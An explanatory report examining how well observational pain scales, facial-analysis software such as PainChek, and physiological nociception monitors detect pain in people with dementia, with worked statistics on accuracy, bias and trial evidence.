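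In the UK study, specificity was 40 / (40 + 26) = 61%, and about two of every three alarms were false. The sensitivity of 92% comes from only 13 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to almost 100%. The 92% is probably also too high, because Jordan had watched the behaviour that earned the points, and had sometimes done the scoring, before deciding who was in pain. A resident who sat quietly through pain could easily have counted as pain-free on both the score and Jordan's judgement.

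The specificity has problems too. Each resident was observed three times and so had three chances to set off a false alarm. But many clinicians use a lower cut-off than Jordan did. *Pain as an underrecognized geriatric syndrome in hospitalized older adults* counts a PAINAD score of 2 as probable pain, and lowering the threshold to 2 could not have reduced the number of false alarms in the UK homes.

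In about half of the 26 cases, the resident did not understand what was happening and became frightened, embarrassed or angry. Several were upset by other residents, and one was bored. Most of the causes were psychological or social, but one resident felt cold and another felt sick. A 79-year-old woman who paced the corridors, frowning and muttering, scored 3. She told staff she had no pain, and settled once she had a quieter lounge to sit in. An 82-year-old woman scored 7 while carers dressed her, because she hit out at them and asked angrily why she couldn't do it herself. She was much calmer a month later, possibly because the home had started sending carers she would recognise.

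A higher cut-off would not have separated the two groups cleanly. During care, the residents in pain scored 5.0 on average and the falsely flagged residents 3.2, but both groups included people who scored 7. During meals, the falsely flagged residents scored higher than those in pain. Grimacing, which earns the full 2 points for the face, was more common among people in pain. Observers recorded it in 6 of their 15 high-scoring observations and in 6 of the other 34, so half of these grimaces came from people whom Jordan judged not to be in pain.

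Some of those judgements may have been wrong. One of the 26 was a 77-year-old woman with osteoarthritis who grimaced and tensed when carers brought a spoon to her mouth and when they helped her out of bed. Jordan thought confusion explained her reaction to the spoon but suspected that pain contributed to her reaction to being moved, and proposed regular paracetamol. The woman died before starting it. A doctor prescribed morphine in her last days, and staff saw no obvious change in her grimacing after she took it.

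### What an alarm is worth at different rates of pain

Suppose a scale has a sensitivity and a specificity of 60%, around the middle of the Dutch range. If 50 of 100 residents are in pain, the scale flags 30 of them and 20 of the others, so 60% of the alarms are correct. If only 15 are in pain, it flags 9 of them and 34 of the other 85, and about 21% of the alarms are correct. Bayes' rule is simpler when written in odds:

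odds of pain after an alarm = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Here the multiplier is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A high score on this scale raises any resident's odds of pain by half, so what a nurse can conclude depends mostly on how likely pain was to begin with. A recent fall or an arthritic knee could easily matter more than the score. A low score is not very reassuring either. In the group where half are in pain, 20 of the 50 people who score low are in pain.

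*Testing the Implementation of the PAIN-CPG-EIT* (Resnick, Galik and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 30 to 80% for how common pain is among nursing-home residents with dementia. Across that range, the share of the same scale's alarms that are correct would rise from 39 to 86%.

The scales themselves may distort such estimates. In the example, the scale flags 43 of 100 residents in a nursing home where 15 are in pain, and 50 of 100 in a home where 50 are. A survey that counted every high score as pain would report similar rates for the two homes, and the rate for the first would be nearly three times the true one. A similar gap appeared in the Dutch study, where 55% of the residents who could answer scored 3 or more on PAIC15 but about 24% reported pain.

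### Replies in defence of the scales

Weak agreement between two measures doesn't show which of them is wrong. People with dementia may misunderstand the question, or say no because they don't want to be a nuisance. If their answers were largely random, even a perfect scale would agree with them poorly. The usual formula for the effect of random error is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

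The Dutch study gives some idea of the size of this effect. Residents' self-reports correlated at 0.47 with their self-reports two months earlier, compared with 0.57 for PAIC15 and 0.55 for PAINAD. If the figures for self-report and PAIC15 are used as reliabilities, the square root of their product is 0.52. Dividing the observed correlations of 0.09 and 0.06 by 0.52 would give true correlations of 0.17 and 0.12. These are still very low, even though the correction is generous, because some of the change over two months must have been real change in pain.

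However, the formula accounts only for random error. A resident who answers "no" to every question is perfectly consistent but may still be in pain. Van der Steen and colleagues also found that PAIC15 distinguished better between residents with and without self-reported pain in the second round, and they suggest that physicians who know a resident may get better answers. These problems don't justify abandoning self-report. In a draft guideline, the British Pain Society (2017) calls it the most valid and reliable indicator of pain and considers it usable even in moderate dementia, if staff are willing to ask in different ways.

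Defenders can also argue that people who can answer are the wrong people to test, because behaviour could be a better guide to pain in people who have lost their speech. Someone who can say "my hip hurts" may have less need to groan. But behaviour could equally be a worse guide in people who cannot speak, because failure to understand was the most common cause of false alarms in the UK homes, and understanding declines as dementia advances.

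Studies of people who cannot report pain have not settled this. In *Pain and delirium in people with dementia*, which also covers 230 patients in two UK hospitals, 35% were delirious and unable to self-report. PAINAD indicated pain at rest in a third of them. *Oral health and orofacial pain in people with dementia* found that hospital patients who could no longer report pain were more likely to show signs of pain in the mouth or face. Such people may have more pain, perhaps from an unnoticed bad tooth, or they may show more of the behaviour that observers score as pain. Jordan's study is more useful because it used a reference standard other than a scale, and specificity in it was no better than in the Dutch residents who could answer.

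The most persuasive defence is that a false alarm for pain may still correctly signal distress. *Distress in dementia* argues that mental and physical pain are equally important and that doctors must treat both effectively. By that standard, nearly all of the 26 false alarms in the UK homes were correct, because the residents were frightened, angry, sad or uncomfortable.

The contents of the scales support this reading. *Tools to Assess Pain or Lack of Comfort in Dementia* (2015) compared the items of four pain tools, including PAINAD and a draft of PAIC, with those of four tools for discomfort, distress or quality of life. The items overlapped considerably, with no clear boundary between the two kinds of tool. Smiling and other positive signs were more common in the discomfort tools, while the pain tools used more plain description and fewer highly subjective items. In the Dutch study, PAIC15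 correlated with the discomfort scale almost as strongly as with PAINAD. The researchers had expected a correlation with discomfort of only 0.30 to 0.50.

Calling a high score distress rather than pain avoids many of the errors, but distress has no obvious treatment. The woman who paced the corridors needed a quiet room, and a nurse who read her score as pain might have given her paracetamol. If she had then calmed down for some other reason, the nurse would probably have concluded that the drug had worked. High scores are therefore more useful as a prompt to look for a cause than as a reason to prescribe.

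### Painkillers as a test of the scales

Giving a painkiller is one way to test a pain scale without questioning the patient. The drug should lower Mrs Novak's score more if her hip hurts than if she is afraid of falling.

*Development and Psychometric Evaluation of the Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD)* (Warden, Hurley and Volicer, 2003) used a quality improvement project to test whether scores responded to painkillers. According to Jordan, scores fell significantly in 25 people after they received an as-needed painkiller. But staff tend to give such drugs when patients are at their worst, and patients often improve from that point anyway, so the scores might have fallen without the drug.

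In Jordan's study, the 13 residents in pain had significantly lower PAINAD scores during care a month after starting treatment. So did the 26 falsely flagged residents, although the study had recommended no pain treatment for them. Jordan concluded that PAINAD can measure the effect of treating pain, but that conclusion is hard to defend because the drops in the two groups did not differ detectably (p = 0.87).

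A randomised trial with a placebo can remove most of this ambiguity. If neither the staff nor the raters know who is getting the drug, natural improvement and hopeful scoring should affect both groups about equally. In a simple additive model, that leaves:

fall on the drug − fall on placebo = fall due to pain relief + fall due to the drug's other effects

The last term may be large for a sedating drug but should be close to zero for paracetamol, so a paracetamol trial gives the cleaner test.

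The best-known trial, *Efficacy of treating pain to reduce behavioural disturbances* (Husebo, Ballard and colleagues, 2011), had no placebo. It studied 352 residents with moderate to severe dementia in 18 Norwegian nursing homes, and randomised whole units to either usual care or eight weeks of stepwise treatment with paracetamol, morphine, a buprenorphine patch or pregabalin. Compared with usual care, agitation fell by 7 points, or 17%, and pain scores on MOBID-2 fell by 1.3 points out of 10 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 1.7). Daily functioning and cognition did not differ between the groups, which is some evidence that the treated residents were not heavily sedated.

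*The Interactive Relationship between Pain, Psychosis, and Agitation in People with Dementia* reports that these residents had to score at least 39 on an agitation inventory to enter the trial, but did not need to have any minimum level of pain. The improvement therefore suggests that untreated pain was causing some of the agitation. However, National Elf Service's *Treating pain in dementia reduces agitation* advises caution because the trial lacked proper blinding, and raters' expectations can influence how they score a groan.

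In a letter to the *BMJ*, the palliative care physician Claud Regnard objected to the clinical conclusion. *Schmerztherapie bei Demenz* by Bonifer reports that he warned against hastily giving painkillers to agitated patients, since opioids carry risks such as constipation. He wanted doctors to finish searching for causes before turning to painkillers.

Placebo-controlled trials have been less encouraging. Jordan describes two early trials of paracetamol. In Chibnall and colleagues' trial, 25 residents became more active and sociable on the drug but no less agitated. Buffum and colleagues gave it to 39 residents with severe dementia and found no significant change in discomfort. A later double-blind trial, *Does paracetamol improve quality of life, discomfort, pain and neuropsychiatric symptoms*, gave each participant paracetamol and placebo in turn. MOBID-2 scores changed by an average of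 0.0 points on paracetamol and −0.2 on placebo, and discomfort and neuropsychiatric symptoms did not differ either.

The simpler explanation for these results is that most people in the later trial had little pain to relieve, though the results could also mean that the scales don't respond to pain relief. *The effect of paracetamol on care dependency and daily functioning*, which describes the 95 people in that trial, reports that only 32% had clinically relevant pain at the start. If paracetamol had lowered those people's scores by 1.3 points, as much as the Norwegian treatment did on average, and had no effect on the rest, the average fall across the whole group would have been about 0.4 points. The confidence interval for the change on paracetamol ran from −0.5 to 0.5, so the trial could have missed an effect of that size. The dose may also have been too weak for some kinds of pain.

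The effect of a strong opioid should be easier to detect. Van der Steen and colleagues describe a small blinded trial of oxycodone in geriatric hospitals, in which four observational scales, including PAINAD, did not distinguish the treated group from the control group. They add that the few other studies of responsiveness found the opposite. Whether a trial finds an effect can also depend on how researchers measure pain. *Effectiveness of treatments for people living with severe dementia* reviews a trial in which pain management lowered observed pain by 1.21 points compared with usual care but did not lower estimated pain.

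Measuring something other than pain behaviour doesn't necessarily show whether someone is in pain. *Long-Term Pain Treatment Did Not Improve Sleep in Nursing Home Patients* reports a 13-week trial in people with dementia and depression, which found no overall difference in sleep between active treatment and placebo. In a comparison made afterwards, patients on buprenorphine slept over an hour longer than before, while those on paracetamol slept about 10 minutes less. Buprenorphine may have relieved pain that was keeping people awake, or it may just have made them sleepy.

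A change in score shows even less for a single patient than it does in a trial. One of the men in Jordan's study scored 7 at bath time, when he shouted, swore and hit out. He had lost weight, and it gradually became clear that he was much worse on the hard bath seat. Staff began to shower him on a chair padded with towels, and he was more settled. At the repeat assessment he was calm in the shower, but he became agitated and scored 8 when carers struggled to get him into a shirt that was too small.

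## Software that reads pain from the face

On PAINAD the face counts for at most 2 of the 10 points, and the observer chooses from only three descriptions. The Facial Action Coding System is much finer, dividing expressions into 46 numbered action units, each produced by one muscle or a small group of muscles. Atee, Hoti and colleagues (2018), in *A novel pain assessment tool incorporating automated facial analysis*, estimate that a coder needs at least 100 hours of training, and then about an hour to code each minute of video. Nursing homes cannot spare that much time, so researchers have written software to do the coding.

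### From a video frame to a score

Rezaei, Moturu and colleagues (2021), in *Unobtrusive Pain Monitoring in Older Adults with Dementia*, built a fully automatic system using videos of 95 older adults, 48 of whom had severe dementia. Cameras filmed each person lying on a bed and then moving with help from a physiotherapist, who was looking for painful areas.

The software finds the face in each frame, crops the picture around it, and places 68 landmarks on the face. It uses the landmarks to redraw the face as if seen from the front, then evens out the contrast. The researchers discarded frames in which the software found no face or the head had turned too far, which left 65% of the frames. People may turn their heads when a movement hurts, so the discarded frames could have shown pain more often than those that were kept.

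The next step is to measure the facial movements and turn them into a score. A widely used formula, the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Index (PSPI), combines six action units (AUs):

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

Here "max" means that only the larger of the two values counts. The units in each pair use parts of the same muscle. The table applies the formula to Mrs Novak, the invented resident with the arthritic hip, as she stands up and later as she laughs with her eyes shut.

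| Action unit | Movement | Possible values | Standing up | Laughing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU4 | Brow lowered | 0–5 | 3 | 0 |
| AU6 | Cheeks raised | 0–5 | 2 | 4 |
| AU7 | Eyelids tightened | 0–5 | 4 | 2 |
| AU9 | Nose wrinkled | 0–5 | 1 | 0 |
| AU10 | Upper lip raised | 0–5 | 2 | 0 |
| AU43 | Eyes closed | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PSPI | | 0–16 | 10 | 5 |

Her grimace scores 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 10, and her laugh scores 0 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. *Faces of Pain in Dementia* (Atee, Hoti and colleagues, 2022) notes that joy also raises the cheeks and sadness also lowers the brow, so both can add to the score.

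Detectors also introduce errors. In *SynPAIN*, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to create a neutral and an expressive face for each of 5,355 artificial people, then ran the commercial detector FaceReader on the images. The average pain score (PSPI) was 6.7 for faces in pain and 4.3 for other expressions, such as talking or laughing. Neutral faces averaged 2.9, although a relaxed face should score close to 0.

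Some systems estimate the PSPI directly from the picture, without first scoring separate action units. The network that Rezaei's team built compares the current frame with a reference picture of the same person at a PSPI of 0 and estimates the difference. This should help with older faces, whose permanent furrows can look like a lowered brow. But if nursing home staff took the reference picture when a resident moved in, and she was in pain that day, the system would tend to underestimate her pain from then on. The network was also trained on human coders' scores, so at best it reproduces their reading of the face.

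### PainChek's nine facial items and 33 others

The face supplies only part of a PainChek score. A carer points a phone or tablet at the resident for about three seconds, and the software records nine action units, the six in the PSPI and three mouth movements, as present or absent. The carer then answers yes or no to 33 items about the resident's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. The app adds up the points and assigns a category: no pain (0 to 6), mild (7 to 11), moderate (12 to 15) or severe (16 to 42). *A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System* (Atee, Hoti and Hughes, 2018) also describes an optional manual mode in which the carer scores the face.

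The nine facial action units can contribute at most 9 points, which alone would count as mild pain, while human observation can contribute up to 33 even if the resident's face never moves. The 2022 study by Atee and colleagues covers 22,194 assessments of 3,144 Australians with dementia who could not report their pain. The average score was 5.0, of which the face contributed 1.2 points and human observation contributed the rest, about three quarters.

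The facial score and the carer's score were only loosely connected, with each extra facial point going with 0.23 extra points on the carer's items. Raised cheeks, the most common facial sign, were almost uninformative. Carers gave an average of 4.1 points on their items when the software detected raised cheeks and 3.7 when it did not. Of the 5,666 assessments with raised cheeks, 3,541 (62%) ended in the "no pain" category. A horizontally stretched mouth was the most informative sign, with an average of 6.6 points when it was detected and 3.7 when it was not, but the PSPI leaves it out.

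Average scores also varied between care homes and programmes, from 7.2 to 19.5, after the researchers adjusted for facial signs, age, sex and the assessor's job. The highest figure is very uncertain, and residents in some homes may have been in more pain. But the variation could also come from differences in how carers answer the 33 items, and better face-reading would not remove those differences.

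PainChek's facial analysis did well against self-report in one small test. In their 2018 paper, Atee and colleagues describe an unpublished study of 43 people with chronic pain, average age 54, who had no cognitive impairment. A cut-off of three or more facial action units identified those with high pain with a sensitivity of 95.7% and a specificity of 95%. The paper's own participants were ten residents with moderate to severe dementia. Among them, the software found an average of 2.5 action units in assessments that the app scored as pain and 1.9 in the others. The same cut-off would probably miss many of the residents whom the app scores as being in pain. Part of the difference between the two averages also arises because the facial points count towards the app's total score.

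### The US validation study

The company tested PainChek Adult in five US nursing homes, four in Iowa and one in New York. PainChek's *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*, a customer support page, describes the study more fully than the published abstract by Mak and colleagues. Two of the abstract's five authors are affiliated with the company. The main analysis included 103 residents who had moderate to severe dementia and, in their carers' judgement, could not reliably report pain.

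Each resident had up to ten weekly sessions, in which two raters assessed them at the same time, once at rest and once after movement. One rater used PainChek and the other the Abbey Pain Scale. Neither rater knew the other's score, the resident's earlier scores or the study coordinator's notes on changes in the resident's condition. This blinding prevented the raters from copying each other, but both still watched the same behaviour.

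| Category | Agreement with Abbey (95% confidence interval) | Target | Target met | Predictive value | Same PainChek category on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | 92.6% (88.7–96.8) | Lower limit above 85% | Yes | 75.5% | 82% |
| Mild | 69.1% (62.0–76.1) | Lower limit above 73% | No | 89.0% | 56% |
| Moderate | 75.0% (65.4–86.8) | Estimate above 73% | Yes | 82.8% | 53% |
| Severe | 83.3% (66.7–100) | Estimate above 73% | Yes | 38.3% | 25% |

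PainChek missed its target for mild pain. It met the targets for moderate and severe pain partly because the study plan set an easier test for them, which required only the estimate itself to exceed 73%. It would have missed both under the rule for mild pain. If the predictive value has its usual meaning, about six in ten of PainChek's "severe" ratings did not match the rating on the Abbey scale. Mak and colleagues attribute this to the small number of severe cases, and the company warns that the app's ability to assess severe pain is uncertain.

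On retest, PainChek's total scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.73 (0.62 to 0.81), compared with 0.59 (0.44 to 0.71) for the Abbey scale. The intervals overlap, so PainChek's advantage is not certain. Only two thirds of the repeat assessments fell in the same category as the first. Some of the differences may reflect real changes in pain, but a nurse who bases treatment on the category could easily decide differently after a second assessment.

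### What agreement with the Abbey scale can prove

The study is fairly good evidence that PainChek can be used in place of the Abbey scale, at least to separate residents who show no signs of pain from the rest. It is much weaker evidence that PainChek measures pain, because the evidence for the Abbey scale is limited and the two tools could share the same errors.

A standard result about correlations shows how little follows from agreement alone. If PainChek correlates with the Abbey scale at a, and the Abbey scale correlates with pain at b, then PainChek's correlation with pain must lie within these limits:

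ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Two early studies found a correlation of about 0.9 between PainChek and the Abbey Pain Scale. If the Abbey scale's correlation with pain is 0.3, PainChek's correlation with pain could be anything from −0.15 to 0.69. If the Abbey scale's correlation with pain is 0.9, the range for PainChek is 0.62 to 1. So a high correlation with the Abbey scale is reassuring only if there is already good reason to trust that scale.

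Earlier studies have the same limitation. The technical note gives PainChek a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 91.4%, but those figures were calculated by treating the Abbey scale's ratings as correct. *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021) used the Abbey scale again, in 302 paired assessments of 22 people. PainChek's developers also chose its cut-offs to agree well with the Abbey categories, so the app's label of "moderate pain" depends on the nurses' impressions behind those categories.

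When patients are at rest, PainChek agrees less well with a scale that its developers did not use to set its cut-offs. In *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025) tested it on 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals. At rest, PainChek's correlation was 0.76 with the Abbey scale, which the developers had used, but only 0.53 with PAINAD. After movement, its correlation with PAINAD was 0.79.

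At rest, PAINAD indicated pain in 40% of patients and the Abbey scale in 43%, but PainChek did so in only 14% of assessments. PainChek and the Abbey scale gave the same category for 60% of patients. Sampson and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but chance alone would produce roughly 53% agreement because both tools so often indicated no pain. Nobody knows which tool was right, so PainChek's lower figure could mean fewer false alarms or more missed pain.

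Two raters using PainChek on people at rest chose the same category 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly everyone falls into one category, and a statistic less prone to this problem was 0.76. Six of the app's items require knowledge of the past week, such as whether the person's sleep has changed, which hospital staff often don't know. Without these items, the correlation between the raters' total scores at rest rose from 0.71 to 0.78.

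### The FDA decision of October 2025

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised PainChek Adult on 6 October 2025 and reissued the order on 15 October to correct a regulation number. The reissued order (FDA, 2025) covers non-verbal nursing home patients diagnosed with moderate to severe dementia, so it would not cover the London hospital patients. Only trained professionals, including doctors, nurses, certified nursing assistants and physical therapists, may use the app.

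The order restricts the app to "adjunctive use", meaning that clinicians may use it to inform their assessment but not as a stand-alone diagnostic tool. This restriction matters for any system that would act on a score without a clinician. The order lists as risks falsely high scores, which could lead to inappropriate treatment, and falsely low scores, which could leave pain untreated. Either error could result from a software fault, a user's mistake or a misread result.

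The FDA placed the app in Class II, meaning it considers general rules and a set of special controls enough to reasonably assure safety and effectiveness. Makers of such software must test its accuracy and retest reliability in the intended patients against "a relevant clinical reference standard". They must also describe the people whose data trained the algorithm, and name any groups for whom the device may work less well or has not been validated. The order does not require self-report as the reference standard, which would be hard to obtain from these patients, so makers can use an observer's checklist instead, even though the device is itself mostly an observer's checklist.

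### How dementia changes the face in pain

Experiments on Alzheimer's disease have found exaggerated facial responses to pain. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* describes a study in which Kunz and colleagues also found stronger facial responses in people with dementia than in people without it. They could record facial responses to pain even in patients who could not give valid verbal ratings.

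The pattern may also depend on the type of dementia. Frontotemporal dementia damages the front of the brain and tends to reduce the emotional side of pain, according to the 2022 study by Atee and colleagues. The app does not record the type of dementia, so they could not check whether the faces in their data differed by type.

People in pain don't all make the same face. In another study by Kunz and colleagues, which Atee's team cites, about 40% of participants with shoulder pain narrowed their eyes when someone moved the joint. About 20% narrowed their eyes and opened their mouths, and about 10% narrowed or closed their eyes and lowered their brows. Only the last pattern comes close to the one that scores highest on the PSPI. Someone who usually responds to pain by opening their mouth would get no PSPI points for it.

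Fear may also produce an expression similar to that of pain, which would make even a strong expression of little use for detecting pain. In 2017, according to *Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia*, researchers had hardly ever trained these systems on people who were distressed but not in pain. Most training videos showed pain, no pain or different degrees of pain. The newer artificial faces do little to fill this gap, because Taati and colleagues' examples of non-pain expressions are talking, laughing and smiling. A system could learn to distinguish pain from laughter and still give a false alarm when a resident is frightened in the bath.

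### Performance on older and unfamiliar faces

Most researchers use the same test videos, which show 25 people with shoulder injuries. Rezaei's team cites a system whose estimates correlated at 0.92 with the coders' scores for these videos. The team's own system, which analyzed older faces, had correlations of 0.46 for men and 0.50 for women. The difficulty of filming people as they move from lying to sitting may explain some of this drop.

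The model performed no worse on people with dementia. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* gives AUCs of 0.86 for people with dementia and 0.85 for those without. When Taati's group retrained and retested the same kind of model on these recordings, the AUCs were 0.79 and 0.76. The group describes these lower figures as replicating the original performance, so the two sources may define a frame with pain differently.

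These AUCs also don't show how many alarms would be false. Only 12.5% of the test frames showed pain. For people with dementia, the average precision was 0.40 (the share of flagged frames that showed pain, averaged across thresholds). So on average, about six in ten flagged frames did not show pain, even by the coders' standard. A monitor could reduce false alarms by waiting for several flagged frames in a row, but it might then miss a brief wince.

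Performance fell further on the artificial faces, none of which the model had seen in training. The AUC was 0.70 overall, 0.73 for young faces and 0.66 for old ones. The label "pain" here means only that someone asked the image generator for a face in pain. The generator may draw pain less convincingly on old faces than on young ones, in which case the lower score for old faces could reflect the images rather than the model. That would help explain why models trained only on old artificial faces did worse on other old faces (0.64) than models trained only on young ones did (0.70).

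Adding 2,895 pairs of artificial elderly faces to the real training data raised average precision on the real videos slightly, from 0.35 to 0.37. For people with dementia, average precision rose from 0.40 to 0.42, but AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.78.

*Real-time evaluation of an automated computer vision system to monitor pain behavior* (Stopyn, Moturu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first live test of the system. Older adults living in the community did three safe heat or cold tasks in a laboratory while the software read their faces. It worked better for women and for more intense expressions. Taati's group reports that the 65 participants had no cognitive impairment and that four nursing homes in Saskatchewan are now testing the system. The nursing home test should be more informative about people with dementia than the laboratory test or the tests on artificial faces.

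### Errors linked to age, skin tone and facial movement

Software must find a face before it can score it. On the artificial faces, FaceReader failed to do this most often for the people and expressions relevant to this report. It missed 6.8% of old faces and 1.2% of young ones, and 6.6% of men's faces and 2.0% of women's. The gaps were largest when the researchers divided the pictures by ethnicity and expression.

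| Group | Neutral face missed | Face in pain missed |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.7% | 29.9% |
| South Asian | 2.3% | 17.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| White | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 3.3% |

If a monitor built on this detector raised no alarm when it failed to find a face, its sensitivity could not exceed about 70% for Black faces, compared with 96% for White faces, even if the rest of the software were perfect. Taati and colleagues attribute the difference to skin tone, but they labelled the pictures by ethnicity and did not measure skin tone. The rates might also be different for real photographs.

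The pattern does not hold for every program. The model from Regina and Toronto had an AUC of 0.70 for Black faces and 0.69 for White ones. Among the ethnic groups as a whole, South Asian faces had the lowest AUC, at 0.67. The model was least accurate on the faces of old East Asian people (0.62), a group under-represented in its training videos. The gap between women (0.75) and men (0.67) was larger than any gap between the ethnic groups as a whole.

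PainChek's maker reports that age, gender, race and ethnicity did not affect the US results, but acknowledges that the participants were less diverse than the US population. The 2022 Australian study found no significant effect of age or gender and had no data on ethnicity. Agreement on the total score is also weak evidence that the face reader is unbiased, because the 33 items the carer scores could hide errors in the nine facial items the software scores.

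Neither the PainChek nor the SynPAIN work measured errors in people with facial paralysis or parkinsonism, a group of movement problems that can leave the face almost still. The US study excluded residents who could not show facial expressions, for example because of a facial palsy. Taati's group says that stroke, Parkinson's disease and Bell's palsy may cause misclassification, and leaves them for future work.

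The scoring rules suggest that both systems would underestimate pain in people with stiff faces. A PSPI system would tend to score a still face near 0, however much pain the person was in. A PainChek total could lose up to nine points, but the cut-offs would stay the same. For example, a resident who would normally score 8, with two of those points from the face, would score 6 with a stiff face, and the result would change from mild pain to no pain.

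## Monitors that read heart rate, skin and pupils

A painful movement can still speed up the heart or make the palms sweat when a person's face is stiff. These changes also occur during surgery, when the patient can't grimace or speak, and several companies sell monitors that measure them. ASRA Pain Medicine News' *Nociception monitors in 2024* (2024) covers the four most common: the Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI), the Surgical Pleth Index (SPI), pupillometry and the Nociception Level index (NOL). Their makers designed them to help anaesthetists dose painkillers during operations. Researchers have since tried several of them, along with a monitor that counts bursts of sweating, on people who are awake and on patients in intensive care.

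### From a surgeon's cut to a faster heartbeat

*Intraoperative Assessment of Surgical Stress Response Using Nociception Monitor* (Hirose, Okutani and colleagues, 2022) describes how the body responds to a surgical cut. The cut activates nerve endings in the skin, which send a signal through the spinal cord to the thalamus and the cortex. In the brainstem, this route branches to the vasomotor centre, which controls the heart and blood vessels. The centre increases activity in the sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for effort, so the heart speeds up, the vessels narrow and blood pressure rises.

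Sweating and pupil size depend on other sympathetic nerves. The nerves to the sweat glands of the palms and soles release acetylcholine, while those to the muscle that widens the pupil release noradrenaline (Fratino, Peluso and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluation of Nociception Using Quantitative Pupillometry and Skin Conductance*). A drug or an injury can therefore suppress one signal and leave the other intact.

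Hirose and colleagues note that noxious signals can reach the cortex even under deep anaesthesia. If a monitor's score jumps when the surgeon cuts an unconscious patient, the monitor has correctly detected nociception, but it would be wrong to read that score as a sign of felt pain.

### What each monitor computes

ANI uses two electrodes on the chest. The heart normally speeds up a little on each breath in and slows on each breath out, and the parasympathetic nerves, which dominate at rest, produce this rhythm. The software measures the intervals between heartbeats and isolates fluctuations of 0.15 to 0.40 cycles per second, or 9 to 24 breaths a minute. It converts their size into a score from 0 to 100, and a low score means nociception. Opioids can slow breathing below 9 breaths a minute, which would move the rhythm out of this band and could lower the score of someone who is comfortable.

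SPI uses a clip on the finger, which records the interval between heartbeats and the size of each pulse wave. The pulse wave shrinks when the vessels narrow. Choi, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of the Surgical Pleth Index and Analgesia Nociception Index*, give the formula, in which the monitor first puts both measurements on a common scale:

SPI = 100 − (0.7 × pulse wave size + 0.3 × heartbeat interval)

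If both values are 60, SPI is 40. If the pulse wave shrinks to 30 and the interval to 50, SPI rises to 64.

NOL combines the pulse wave, skin conductance, temperature and movement. According to *Pain assessment using physiological responses/markers in different types of pain*, a random forest, which pools the results of many decision trees, turns these signals into a score. Hirose and colleagues describe the scale of stimuli underlying the score, in which 0 is no noxious stimulus, 3 to 4 is a small skin incision and 7 to 10 is an extreme stimulus. The scale grades what happens to the patient and does not include anyone's report of pain.

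The Pupillary Pain Index (PPI) measures how readily a patient's pupil widens in response to electric shocks. A pupillometer gives one-second shocks to the arm, starting at 10 milliamps and rising in steps of 10 to a maximum of 60, and stops when the pupil has widened by 13%. The less current this takes, the higher the score, from 1 to 9. The score shows how strongly the patient would react to a new stimulus, which is useful before a painful procedure, but it doesn't show whether the patient is in pain now.

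The skin conductance monitor passes a tiny current between electrodes on the palm and counts the peaks in conductance that bursts of sweating cause. It averages over 15 seconds, so the maker's limit for "absence of pain", 0.07 peaks per second, is one peak in that time. Four peaks (0.27 per second) are supposed to indicate a pain rating above 4.

| Monitor | Score when nociception rises | Common sign of inadequate pain relief |
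|---|---|---|
| ANI | Falls | Below 50 |
| SPI | Rises | Above 50 |
| NOL | Rises | Above 25 |
| PPI | Rises | Above 3 or 4 |
| Skin conductance | Rises | More than 0.07 peaks per second |

Some of these limits are uncertain. Bardol, Pan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Pharmacokinetic pharmacodynamic modeling of analgesics and sedatives in children* that the ideal SPI during surgery may be closer to 30 than to 50.

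### Detecting a shock under anaesthesia

ANI can do very well in the setting its maker designed it for. *The validity and applications of the analgesia nociception index* (Hum, Christophides and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Funcke and colleagues gave electric shocks to 38 anaesthetised patients. ANI detected the shocks with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 98.5%. Of the 17 studies of experimental or surgical stimuli in the paper's tables, 16 concluded that ANI reflects nociception.

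Anaesthesia makes the task easier. The researchers know when the stimulus arrives, a ventilator usually keeps the breathing regular, and an unconscious patient can't be startled by the equipment or worried about the next shock. The reference standard is the shock itself, so the figures measure how well ANI detects a stimulus that the patient doesn't feel.

### ANI against the ratings of people who are awake

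*Comparison between Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI) and self-reported measures for diagnosing pain* (Baroni, Abreu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 16 studies of 1,602 conscious people. ANI should fall as pain rises, so a useful monitor would have a strongly negative correlation with self-reported pain. In seven studies of patients who had just had a general anaesthetic, the pooled correlation was −0.098 (95% confidence interval −0.397 to 0.220). Two studies of volunteers who received electric shocks gave a similar figure, −0.089.

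However, the figure for surgical patients appears to contain a mistake. Two of the seven studies, both by Boselli and colleagues, reported r² values of 0.41 and 0.33 for fitted lines that sloped downwards, so their correlations were about −0.64 and −0.57. Entering 0.41 and 0.33 as positive correlations reproduces the published result exactly, including its confidence interval. With the corrected values, the same method gives a pooled correlation of about −0.40 (−0.58 to −0.18). ANI would then account for about 16% of the variation in pain ratings, which is too little to judge one patient's pain.

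Both averages hide large differences between studies, whose correlations ranged from −0.71 to 0.07. I², the share of the variation between results that sampling error does not explain, was 96% as published and is about 92% after the correction.

The AUCs range from 0.39 to 0.94. The two lowest, 0.39 and 0.43, come from studies in which ANI was slightly lower in people with more pain, as it should be. These AUCs were probably calculated the wrong way round, in which case the true values are 0.61 and 0.57. Even with that correction, the results range from barely better than guessing to apparently good enough for a hospital to buy the monitor.

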